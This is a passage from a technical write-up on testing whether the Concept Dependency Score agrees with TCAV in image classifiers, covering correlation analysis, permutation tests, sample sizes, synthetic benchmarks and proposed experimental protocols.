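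The simplest analysis ignores the grouping and correlates all 12 pairs for a class. For zebra, the average CDS is 0.165 and the average TCAV score is 0.5775. Stripes in GoogleNet, with scores of 0.17 and 0.78, are therefore 0.005 above the first average and 0.2025 above the second, and the product of these deviations is about 0.001. Adding up the 12 products gives 0.2210. The squared deviations add up to 0.2209 for the CDS and 0.5938 for TCAV, so

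r = 0.2210 ÷ √(0.2209 × 0.5938) = 0.61

The same steps for basketball give 0.3132 ÷ √(0.3325 × 0.5221) = 0.75.

The standard confidence interval for a correlation uses Fisher's z-transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* explains that z has a variance of about 1 ÷ (N − 3) when the N pairs are independent and follow a two-dimensional bell curve. With 12 pairs, the standard error is 1/3. For zebra, z is 0.709 and its interval is 0.056 to 1.362, which converts back to correlations of 0.06 to 0.88. For basketball, the interval for the correlation is 0.31 to 0.93.

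These intervals are already wide, and they are calculated as if the pairs were independent, which they are not. The pooled correlation also mixes two questions. One is whether concepts with a high mean CDS also have a high TCAV score. The other is whether a network with an unusually high CDS for stripes also has an unusually high TCAV score for stripes.

### Separating concepts from networks

This problem also arises in medical studies that measure each patient several times. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, describe 47 paired measurements of pH and carbon dioxide from eight patients. Pooling them gives a correlation of −0.07. Within patients, pH tends to fall as carbon dioxide rises, with a correlation of −0.51. The pooled correlation is weaker because the patients differ in their average levels.

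In the CAVLI tables, the concepts correspond to the patients and the three networks to the repeated measurements. The first step is to average each concept's scores over the networks.

| Class | Concept | CDS, average of three networks | TCAV, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Stripes | 0.283 | 0.830 |
| Zebra | Grassland | 0.243 | 0.713 |
| Zebra | Horse | 0.097 | 0.423 |
| Zebra | Indoor | 0.037 | 0.343 |
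| Basketball | Ball | 0.323 | 0.703 |
| Basketball | Race | 0.213 | 0.587 |
| Basketball | Jersey | 0.213 | 0.567 |
| Basketball | Female | −0.047 | 0.340 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.995 for zebra and 0.996 for basketball. This is the between-concept correlation.

The within-concept correlation is calculated after subtracting each concept's average from its three scores on each measure. For stripes in GoogleNet, this gives 0.17 − 0.283 = −0.113 for the CDS and 0.78 − 0.83 = −0.05 for TCAV. As a check on the arithmetic, the between-concept and within-concept sums of squares and products should add up to the totals, though the last digits may differ slightly because of rounding.

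| Class | Part | CDS squares | TCAV squares | Products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | All 12 pairs | 0.2209 | 0.5938 | 0.2210 | 0.61 |
| Zebra | Between concepts | 0.1238 | 0.4824 | 0.2433 | 0.995 |
| Zebra | Within concepts | 0.0971 | 0.1114 | −0.0224 | −0.22 |
| Basketball | All 12 pairs | 0.3325 | 0.5221 | 0.3132 | 0.75 |
| Basketball | Between concepts | 0.2222 | 0.2077 | 0.2140 | 0.996 |
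| Basketball | Within concepts | 0.1103 | 0.3144 | 0.0991 | 0.53 |

The tables therefore give much stronger evidence that the two scores agree on which concepts matter than that they agree on which network relies more on a given concept. They give an auditor almost no support for using the mean CDS to pick, for example, the network least dependent on race.

The within-concept correlations are also imprecise. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, give the degrees of freedom as N(k − 1) − 1, where N is the number of groups and k the number of measurements in each. With four concepts and three networks, there are seven degrees of freedom. The 95% intervals run from about −0.77 to 0.52 for zebra and from −0.20 to 0.88 for basketball, so both include zero.

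For both zebra and basketball, nearly all of the within-concept correlation comes from a single concept. For zebra, that concept is "indoor", which has its lowest mean CDS in InceptionNet but its lowest TCAV score in GoogleNet. Removing it changes the correlation from −0.22 to 0.07. For basketball, the concept is "jersey", for which both scores fall from GoogleNet to ResNet to InceptionNet. Removing it changes the correlation from 0.53 to −0.05.

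A network may also have higher scores for every concept, perhaps only because its activations have a different scale. Subtracting each network's average as well removes these shifts, so the adjusted scores show whether a network relies unusually heavily on stripes, for example, compared with its other concepts. The correlations are then −0.54 for zebra and 0.63 for basketball, with even fewer degrees of freedom. It is hard to draw any conclusion from them because they have opposite signs.

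### What four concepts and three networks can show

The between-concept correlations look very strong, but each comes from only four points. If the two scores were unrelated and the four pairs were independent draws from a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely. A correlation at least as far from zero as 0.995 would then occur about once in 200 tries, which is real evidence that the pattern is not due to chance.

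It is weak evidence about other concepts, though, because Shukla and colleagues did not choose theirs at random. The zebra set consists of two concepts with high scores and two with much lower ones, and any two measures that separate the pairs will correlate strongly. The order within a pair matters little. If the suspected swap of the CDS columns for stripes and grassland is reversed, the between-concept correlation is still 0.94, although the two measures then disagree about the top concept. The pooled correlation falls only from 0.61 to 0.57.

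Three networks are too few to say much about how networks differ, and TCAV may not measure those differences well. Its scores for stripes differ by at most 0.09 across the three networks (0.78, 0.87 and 0.84). TCAV scores for the same concept can vary across the layers of one network, as He and colleagues found, so choosing a different layer could reorder the three networks. TCAV also discards the size of each sensitivity. De Santis and colleagues compared networks that relied to different degrees on tags in their training pictures. Several had high TCAV scores for both the tags and the pictured objects, even though the two contributed by considerably different amounts.

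Retraining a network can change TCAV's concept rankings as much as changing its architecture. In the melanoma study, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.318 between networks with the same architecture but different random starting points, and 0.072 between different classifiers. This was partly because many scores came from layers followed only by averaging and a linear step. But if the rankings change every time a network is retrained, there is no reason to expect a per-image score to track those changes from one network to the next.

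### Rank correlation within each network

A better analysis starts by calculating a separate correlation for each network and layer, which avoids comparing CDS values from networks with different scales. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank, is suitable because TCAV cannot exceed 1 and there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two scores. Here are both kinds of correlation for the published scores, each calculated from four concepts.

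| Class | Network | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | GoogleNet | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Zebra | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Zebra | InceptionNet | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Basketball | GoogleNet | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Basketball | ResNet | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Basketball | InceptionNet | 0.98 | 0.95 |

All six Spearman correlations are positive, averaging 0.71 for zebra and 0.92 for basketball. With only four concepts, swapping two adjacent concepts in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.80, so the differences between the networks mean very little.

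Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used this design on a much larger scale in *Hide and Seek*. They compared several class-level concept scores with the effect of masking the concept in the image, and reported a separate Spearman correlation for each of three networks. There were 52 class-concept pairs for celebrity faces and 2,060 for everyday scenes, though the 2,060 came from only 103 concepts in 20 classes. Combining classes can also create a correlation if both measures are generally higher for some classes, so it is safer to rank the concepts within each class first.

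### Shuffling whole concepts

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce agreement this strong. The analyst shuffles the TCAV scores among the concepts many times and recomputes the correlation each time. The one-sided p-value is the share of these correlations that are at least as high as the real one.

The shuffle must keep each concept's TCAV scores together and in the same order. For example, all the scores for stripes, from every network and layer, could move as a block to grassland. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability.

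Four concepts can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/24, or 0.042. Basketball gets this value because its real arrangement has the highest average Spearman correlation of the 24. If we instead shuffle the concepts separately in each network, there are 24³ = 13,824 arrangements, and 14 of them have an average correlation at least as high as the real one, which gives p = 0.001. This p-value is about 40 times smaller only because the shuffle treats the three networks as independent.

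For zebra, four of the 24 arrangements match or beat the real one, so p = 0.17. Swapping stripes with grassland, or indoor with horse, would improve the average rank correlation. If we add the results for the two classes and shuffle each class's concepts separately, 7 of the 576 joint arrangements do at least as well as the real one, so p = 0.012. This is moderate evidence that the two scores rank these eight concepts similarly. We can't tell from this test whether the overlap coefficient γ contributes to the agreement, because both scores depend on conceptual sensitivity.

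*Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on each other, but loses some statistical power. The loss is large with four concepts. With 30, there are too many arrangements to try them all, and a random sample of 10,000 is enough.

### A mixed-effects model

With many concepts and several networks, a mixed-effects model can answer both questions at once. One version is

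TCAV(c, m) = a_m + b × B_c + w × W_cm + u_c + error

Here c is the concept and m is the network. B_c is the concept's average CDS over the networks, and W_cm is the deviation of its CDS in network m from that average. The constant a_m gives each network its own general level of TCAV. Each concept also has a random offset, u_c, because errors in scores for the same concept tend to be correlated.

The slope b describes agreement between the two scores across concepts, and w describes their agreement across networks. A model with one slope would combine the two kinds of agreement, as the pooled correlation does. The CDS values should first be put on a common scale, for instance by dividing the values from each network and layer by their standard deviation across concepts.

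Such a model needs more data than the CAVLI tables contain. Bakdash and Marusich give five groups as the usual minimum for estimating a random effect, and Shukla and colleagues have four concepts per class. A new study with only three networks could reasonably give the networks fixed constants, as above, but its conclusions would then apply only to those three. Plotting the data is also worthwhile, because a straight line fits badly if many TCAV scores are close to 0 or 1.

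### How many concepts are enough

The sample size needed to detect a correlation r, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, is approximately

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z]² + 3

where z is again Fisher's transformation of r. For r = 0.5, z is 0.549 and N is about 29. A correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 independent pairs, and 0.7 takes about 13. These are numbers of concepts if the question is about concepts. Twelve pairs from four concepts do not count as 12, and "dog" and "canine" hardly count as two.

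Detecting a correlation only means distinguishing it from zero, which is a weak test for a score that is supposed to match TCAV. If 29 concepts gave a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from 0.16 to 0.73. A stricter goal is to have the whole interval above 0.6, which takes about 27 concepts if the observed correlation is 0.8 and about 130 if it is 0.7. Noise in either score lowers the correlation the analyst can expect to observe, so the calculation should start from that lower value.

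*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that studies of this size are practical. It applied TCAV and Visual-TCAV to 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, at two layers of each of four networks, giving 328 combinations of concept, layer and network. The study compared real concept images with generated ones, and it matched each concept with a single relevant class, such as "dotted" with "dalmatian". A comparison of the CDS with TCAV would need to score all 41 concepts for the same class, because testing only relevant concepts leaves out the low and neutral scores.

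In a comparison of how much different networks rely on stripes, each network is one independent observation. Adding concepts will not make up for having only three networks. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 for one concept would take about 29.

### Correlation is not agreement in value

Even a correlation of 1 would not show that the two scores have the same values. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, illustrated this with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The meters' readings on 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, but the smaller meter's readings could be about 80 litres per minute below the larger one's or 76 above them. Bland and Altman considered this unacceptable for clinical use.

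Their alternative is to subtract one reading from the other for each person, then find the average difference d and the standard deviation s of the differences. About 95% of the differences should lie between d − 2s and d + 2s, which they call the limits of agreement. Doctors then judge whether differences of that size matter, ideally against a tolerance set in advance.

This method does not apply directly to the CDS and TCAV. For stripes in GoogleNet, the difference of 0.78 − 0.17 = 0.61 is meaningless because the two scores have different units and neutral points, and rescaling the activations would change only the CDS.

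Standardising both scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 makes it possible to subtract one from the other. However, the standard deviation of the differences is then always √(2(1 − r)), so it adds no information beyond the correlation r.

Replacing the mean CDS with the share of images on which the score is positive also fails. The ordinary CDS ignores the concept's direction, so its share does not measure whether the concept favours the class. The version that restores the direction, |γ| × CS, is positive exactly when the sensitivity is positive, except where γ is zero. Its share is then the TCAV score itself, so the two agree perfectly by construction.

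Limits of agreement are still useful for checking how repeatable each score is. An analyst can compute the TCAV score of every concept twice, from separate sets of concept images, and find the limits for the differences. If the limits are ±0.15, a gap of 0.09 between two networks is well within the variation caused by the choice of concept images. The analyst can do the same for the mean CDS at one layer of one network.

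Bland and Altman also warn that a correlation depends on the range of values in the sample. For the zebra scores, the correlation is 0.61 across all 12 pairs, but only 0.27 among the six pairs for stripes and grassland and −0.27 among the six for indoor and horse. The pooled correlation comes from the gap between the two groups. Researchers who include only concepts that obviously matter or obviously don't can therefore expect a high correlation from almost any sensible score.

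### A protocol to fix in advance

With several layers, outputs, summaries and correlation coefficients to choose from, an analyst who tries them all will probably find a combination that looks good. The melanoma study guarded against this by writing each decision rule into the code before the run that tested it, and by reporting the rule that failed along with those that passed. For one rule, it also printed a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. It did not register the rules with an outside body, which would have been a stronger safeguard.

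A protocol for comparing the mean CDS with TCAV could read as follows.

1. State whether the claim is about concepts or about networks. For a claim about concepts, count concepts as the sample.
2. List at least 30 concepts per class, including some that should be irrelevant and some that should count against the class. Fix the direction of each, such as "striped" and not "not striped", and leave out near-synonyms.
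3. Name the networks, the layers and the output, and use the same ones for both scores. Choose layers with a nonlinear step after them.
4. Compute the mean CDS, the mean of |γ| × CS and the mean CS. Train the CAVs for these scores on one half of the concept images and the CAVs for TCAV on the other half.
5. Keep every concept whose CAV recognises new examples well enough, by a threshold set beforehand. Do not drop concepts because their TCAV scores are not significant, since removing the middle of the range tends to raise the correlation.
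6. Take the Spearman correlation across concepts within each class, network and layer as the main result, and the median of these correlations as the summary. Print all of them.
7. Test the summary with 10,000 shuffles of whole concepts, and get its interval by resampling whole concepts.
8. Set the standard for success. One possibility is a median of at least 0.7, an interval entirely above 0.5, and a higher correlation with TCAV than the mean CS achieves, with an interval for that difference that excludes zero.
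9. Publish the full table of scores, the code and the result, including a failure. Label any analysis added later as exploratory.

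## Checking both scores against known concept dependence

A per-image score could pass every step of such a protocol and still be wrong, because TCAV may be wrong too. The CDS and TCAV use the same CAV and gradient, so one error can bias both scores in the same direction. To test whether a score measures reliance on a concept, researchers need classifiers whose reliance they already know, usually because they built the training images themselves.

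Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Their warnings still matter because a 2026 review of methods for explaining classifiers of tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, lists support for "causal probing" among TCAV's strengths.

### A classifier that ignores colour

Schrouff and colleagues used BARS, a set of synthetic images that each show one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to recognise the bar's orientation, with the colours balanced between the two classes. The network classified every test image correctly, and changing a bar's colour altered the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average.

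TCAV nevertheless gave colour a significant score at two of the three layers. The network barely used colour but still encoded it, and linear classifiers could separate red from green bars perfectly at every layer. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV discards their size.

A small error in a CAV's direction can give an irrelevant concept a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Suppose one activation encodes colour, another encodes orientation, and the gradient is (0, 1). The correct CAV for "green" is (1, 0), but a CAV of (0.99995, 0.01) gives a TCAV score of 1, and the opposite tilt gives 0. Schrouff and colleagues found that scores for irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1 when they resampled the images used to train the CAV.

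The mean CS in this example is 0.01 or −0.01, which is close to the right answer. The CDS also keeps the size of the sensitivity, so it might handle such cases better than TCAV. A weak correlation with TCAV would then be evidence for the CDS.

TCAV does not fail on every balanced data set. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) also trained a classifier on balanced bars, and they describe TCAV's importance for colour in that classifier as zero. Their problems with TCAV arose when they unbalanced the colours.

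### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average change in a classifier's output when someone adds the concept to an image and leaves everything else alone:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent, and E is the average over images. The word "do" marks an intervention. With BARS, the researchers could draw each bar in both colours and average the difference in output.

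Without the intervention, the comparison mixes the concept's effect with the effects of whatever tends to appear alongside it. Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A bicycle classifier would give higher outputs for photographs with cars, even if editing out the cars didn't change its outputs.

They trained several classifiers on bars with different colour imbalances:

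| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Two classifiers had a TCAV score of 1.00, but the concept had no effect in one and the largest effect in the other. The correlation between TCAV and the true effect is 0.99 without the 90/10 classifier and 0.53 with it. A score that looks excellent on a few networks can therefore look much less accurate when one more is added.

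The CAV is a likely source of the error. If most of the red examples are horizontal, the CAV for "red" may tilt towards "horizontal", just as one for "striped" can tilt towards "animal". In the example with two activations, a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) gives a TCAV score of 1 and a mean CS of 0.6, and the CDS would use the same inflated sensitivity. All three scores could therefore wrongly indicate that the network relies on colour. Training the CAV on equal numbers of horizontal and vertical red bars would remove this bias.

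Goyal and colleagues also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained four classifiers to tell the two rooms apart. The object's true effects were 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, and its TCAV scores were 0.72, 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. TCAV therefore put the four classifiers in the right order. Goyal and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the object's importance, but the two measures have different scales, so a TCAV score of 0.94 for a true effect of 0.33 is not in itself an error. TCAV's clear errors are its high scores for colours that had no effect.

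### The model contrast score

Another approach compares two classifiers, one that needs the concept and one that does not. For this comparison, Yang and Kim (2019) built a data set called BAM, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for every combination. They trained one classifier to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

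They checked that the two classifiers differed as intended. Removing the objects cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91% to 10%, no better than guessing, while the scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Blanking out the scenes had the opposite effect.

The model contrast score is a concept's score in the classifier that depends on the concept minus its score in the other classifier. If "dog" has a TCAV score of 0.9 in the object classifier and 0.5 in the scene classifier, the contrast is 0.4.

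TCAV had a higher contrast on this test than any of the pixel-based methods in the comparison. Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs appearing in one scene class for the first, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. Dogs are a useful clue when they appear only in bamboo forests, but not when they appear in every class. Yang and Kim measured how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog, and TCAV's contrast tracked this fall more closely than any other method's. However, the falls were 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six classifiers and between −1 and 2 points for the other four, so a method could do well just by separating these two groups.

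Schrouff and colleagues used a stricter version to compare TCAV with the average of ICS, their per-image score. They subtracted the concept's highest TCAV score for any class of the second classifier:

contrast = TCAV(concept's own class, classifier 1) − highest TCAV(any class, classifier 2)

They consider a contrast of 0.5 ideal for TCAV, since a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. But if the scores for an irrelevant concept vary around 0.5, the highest of ten scores will usually be well above 0.5, so TCAV is unlikely to reach that contrast on BAM. For ICS, a larger contrast is better.

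On BARS, they compared the orientation classifier with one they trained to recognise colour. With a black image as the baseline, the median ICS contrast was between 0.33 and 0.56 for both concepts at all three layers, and every 95% interval was above zero. The median TCAV contrast was 0.00, 0.93 or 1.00, and in five of the six cases its interval ran from 0 to 1.

The orientation half of this comparison is unfair to TCAV. In the colour classifier, the CAVs for orientation could hardly tell horizontal from vertical bars, scoring 51 to 59% where chance is 50%, and a careful analyst would have discarded them. The colour results are more damaging to TCAV, because the CAVs for colour had perfect scores in both classifiers.

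The BAM results depend heavily on the layer. These are for ResNet-50 with three objects and three scenes as concepts, and the concept-forgetting baseline for ICS:

| Layer | Median TCAV contrasts | TCAV intervals above 0 | Median ICS contrasts | ICS intervals above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 0.04 to 0.55 | 2 of 6 | −0.03 to 0.25 | 1 of 6 |
| conv4 | 0.37 to 0.70 | 3 of 6 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 3 of 6 |
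| conv5 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0 of 6 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 6 of 6 |
| Last | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0 of 6 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 6 of 6 |

ICS is clearly better than TCAV only at the two deepest layers. At conv4, the TCAV contrasts were scattered around the ideal of 0.5. The deepest layers have few or no nonlinear steps after them, and a TCAV score from a single CAV tends to be 0 or 1 there. Some of ICS's advantage may therefore come from testing TCAV where it works worst. The ICS results also depend on the baseline. With a black image, the median ICS contrasts were only 0.15 to 0.21 at the last layer and 0.02 or less at conv4.

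This may also explain why Yang and Kim reached a more favourable conclusion. They averaged TCAV scores over the layers that passed a significance test, which smooths out scores that flip between 0 and 1. Schrouff and colleagues calculated a contrast for each CAV and layer separately.

### The basketball classifier

TCAV and ICS also gave different results for the ImageNet classifier, an EfficientNet-B3. On basketball photographs, Schrouff and colleagues found high TCAV scores for gender and race but no ICS effect beyond chance. The ball, jersey, floor and hoop concepts all had a TCAV score of 1, while average ICS was highest for the ball, followed by the hoop.

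Nobody knows how much this classifier relied on gender or race, so the high TCAV scores for both can't be dismissed as false alarms. The CAV for race recognised only 75% of new examples, compared with 94% for gender and about 99% for the basketball concepts. Schrouff and colleagues note that a poorly estimated CAV can make ICS far too small, at least in the simple case where they derived a formula for it. Editing the players' skin tone and recording the change in the output would be a more direct test of the classifier's reliance on race.

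### Matching human annotations

Some researchers have judged concept scores by how often the concept appears in a class. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replaced the CAV with a region of activations that can have a curved boundary. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside that region. They then correlated TCAR and TCAV with the share of images in which human annotators had marked the concept:

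| Data set | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR more faithfully reflects how classes and concepts are associated. That is a fair description of the data, but it does not show what the classifier relies on, because TCAR never uses the class output. Replacing all the weights after the chosen layer with random ones would make the classifier's predictions meaningless but leave every TCAR score unchanged.

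The annotated share also doesn't show whether a network relies on a concept. In the BARS set where 90% of the horizontal bars were red, the share for "red" was 0.9, although the network ignored colour. A score that matched the share perfectly would have wrongly indicated that the network relied on red. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts with clear links to the classes and argue that the models could be expected to use them, but a classifier could still recognise crows by their beaks and ignore their wing colour.

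*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposes three measures that also rely on annotations. They check whether a concept's importance across classes matches the annotators' values, whether the most important concepts are present in the image, and whether the model's activations for a concept fall in the right place. In tests on models that route their predictions through CAV-based concept scores, even the most important concepts were often absent from the image. This is a good reason to distrust the concept labels, but it is weaker evidence about what the classifier relies on, because a classifier that used the wrong cue would also fail these checks even if the explanation described it correctly.

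### Newer tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented by Kumar and Ahuja at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, introduces SURF, a measure that tests whether an explanation can reproduce the model's outputs. SURF predicts each class's logit by multiplying each concept's strength in the image by its stated importance and adding up the results. One version of the error compares the predicted and actual probabilities across all classes, and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

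Kumar and Ahuja first tested the SURF measure. They built a perfect explanation from the network's own final weights, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomized the concept directions too. SURF's error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 when both were random. An earlier measure still gave a perfect result with random importances because it doesn't use importances. Another measure's error fell from 0.865 to 0.125 when the whole explanation was random.

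Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that discover their own concepts. On an object classifier, the errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932, and they concluded that none of the methods was faithful. The benchmark does not cover TCAV or the CDS, and it would not suit them. A few concepts chosen by an analyst cannot be expected to reproduce every logit, and SURF works only at the final layer, where the CDS of a logit is undefined. The randomisation check is still useful, because any test of the CDS should give worse results when the overlap coefficients or CAVs are random.

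Kumar and Ahuja also criticise tests that delete a concept and measure the effect. Greying out part of an image may leave some of the concept behind, disturb other concepts, or produce an image unlike any the network was trained on. CAVLI's masked copies have the same problems, so deletion would be a poor way to check the CDS.

Some researchers change the concept inside the network instead. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, describes each image by a set of concept coefficients. It alters those coefficients using a second image and checks whether the detector's prediction matches its prediction for the second image. This test can show that the coefficients affect the output, but not that they are named correctly, because a direction called "red" that actually represents "horizontal" would also pass.

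Changing the image avoids that problem if the edit is good. For language models, *CEBaB* (2022) compared the changes that explanation methods predicted with the actual changes in output between paired texts. Most of the methods tested, which included TCAV, could not beat a simple baseline. For images, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses image editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, to change one concept at a time. Software then outlines the region that should have changed and requires enough change inside it and very little outside.

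That check matters because a poor edit can hide a real effect. When Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to recolour existing bars, they estimated an effect of 0.04 on a classifier, although the true effect was 0.39. Changing one concept can also change others. In the face example of *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so an analyst has to decide in advance whether the "effect of age" includes those changes.

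### One test for the CDS, TCAV and the mean CS

Pasted objects make it possible to test all three scores against the same known effects. A suitable experiment could run as follows.

1. **Build the training images.** Choose two similar scenes, such as bathrooms and showers, and 30 objects. Paste one object into each photograph. Ten of the objects should appear mostly in bathrooms, ten mostly in showers and ten equally often in both. The scenes must be hard to tell apart, because Goyal and colleagues found that classifiers otherwise learned to ignore the object.
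2. **Train nine networks.** Rotate the objects between the three groups, so that each object spends three networks in each group. This separates the effect of the training bias from anything peculiar to the object.
3. **Measure the true effects.** Paste each object into new bathroom photographs and record the bathroom logit minus the shower logit. Subtract the result for a control object of the same size, in the same place, that appeared equally often in both scenes. This removes the effect of covering part of the room. The average difference is the object's true effect, and it may be near zero even for an object with a strong training bias.
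4. **Train two sets of CAVs.** For the balanced set, show each object equally often in bathrooms and showers. For the biased set, keep the proportions from the training images.
5. **Compute the scores.** Use the photographs from step 3 that contain the object, the same difference in logits, and a layer with a nonlinear step after it. Calculate the mean CDS, the TCAV score and the mean CS.
6. **Compare each score with the true effects.** Within each network, take the rank correlation across the 30 objects. The CDS ignores a concept's direction, so compare it with the size of the effect, and do the same for |mean CS| and |TCAV − 0.5|. Then compare TCAV, the mean CS and the mean of |γ| × CS with the signed effect.
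7. **Repeat with randomised parts.** Shuffle the overlap coefficients between objects, then replace the CAVs with ones trained on shuffled labels.

Each hypothesis about the CDS predicts a different pattern:

| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The overlap coefficient adds information about reliance | The mean CDS tracks the size of the effect better than \|mean CS\| does, and shuffling the coefficients removes the advantage |
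| The CDS only passes on conceptual sensitivity | The mean CDS does no better than \|mean CS\|, and shuffling the coefficients makes little difference |
| A faulty CAV misleads both the CDS and TCAV | With biased CAVs, the two scores agree with each other but not with the true effects; with balanced CAVs, both improve |
| TCAV fails because it discards size | The mean CS and mean CDS track the effects, while TCAV gives scores near 0 or 1 to objects with no effect |
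| None of the scores measures reliance | All three do about as well with shuffled-label CAVs as with real ones |

More than one of these could be true. For example, a faulty CAV could distort both scores, while the overlap coefficient still adds useful information once the CAVs are balanced. The objects with no measured effect are worth checking separately, because a score can rank 30 objects well and still indicate reliance on several that the network doesn't use.

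## What agreement or disagreement of averages says about single images

The Concept Dependency Score describes one photograph, but every test so far has compared class averages. An average can be right even if all the individual scores used to compute it are wrong.

### Shuffling the scores

Suppose an analyst scores 100 zebra photographs for "striped", and a software bug then assigns every score to the wrong photograph. The mean CDS does not change, because the 100 scores are still the same. If the bug does this for every concept, the correlation between mean CDS and TCAV does not change either. A test on means therefore cannot show that any photograph has the right score.

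Here are two invented scores for four zebra photographs, next to the drop in the zebra logit when someone removes the stripes:

| Photograph | Drop in logit without stripes | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Score A ranks the photographs correctly, and score B ranks them in reverse. Both have the same mean and the same share of positive values, so no comparison with TCAV could distinguish them. A score of 0.3 for every photograph would also have the same mean, but it would contain no information about individual photographs.

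The sociologist William Robinson described this problem in 1950. Using the 1930 US census, he found that states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation was about +0.12, so foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where illiteracy was low. Robinson called the correlation between group averages an "ecological correlation" and warned against using it to draw conclusions about individuals. In a comparison of mean CDS with TCAV, the concepts correspond to his states and the photographs to their residents.

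Still, if every photograph had the right score, the average would also be right, so a persistent mismatch with a sound class-level measure means that some individual scores are wrong. The comparison with TCAV is therefore a necessary check, though a weak one. It also assumes that TCAV is sound, but TCAV gave colour a significant score in a network that barely used colour. A per-image score that disagreed with TCAV in that case could be the better measure.

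### Why overlap is not enough

CAVLI justifies its individual scores by the overlap between the regions behind the decision and the regions linked to the concept. In the thesis, Shukla concedes that this overlap shows only association, the first rung of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The higher rungs concern what happens when someone intervenes and what would have happened otherwise. In the thesis's example, the regions for skin colour and smiling overlap in a face, so both concepts could get a high CDS even though only one influenced the decision.

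CAVLI intervenes on the image by masking superpixels, then records the model's output. Shukla describes each masked copy as a counterfactual that shows what the model would predict without that region. But a cheek contains both skin colour and part of the smile, so masking it cannot separate their effects. To separate them, someone has to change the skin colour without changing the smile.

### Testing the score image by image

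Editing the concept in each photograph gives a direct test:

1. Choose 100 photographs of the class that show the concept.
2. Make a copy of each photograph with the concept removed and everything else unchanged.
3. Subtract the class logit for the copy from the logit for the original. The difference is the concept's effect on that photograph.
4. Correlate the effects with the per-image scores across the 100 photographs.

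As in the experiment with pasted objects, the analyst should compare the CDS with the size of the effect, and |γ| × CS with the signed effect.

Each photograph is now an observation. With 100 photographs, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.28. A score with this correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the effects, so detecting it would be weak support for reading individual scores. An observed correlation of 0.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.79, would be much better support.

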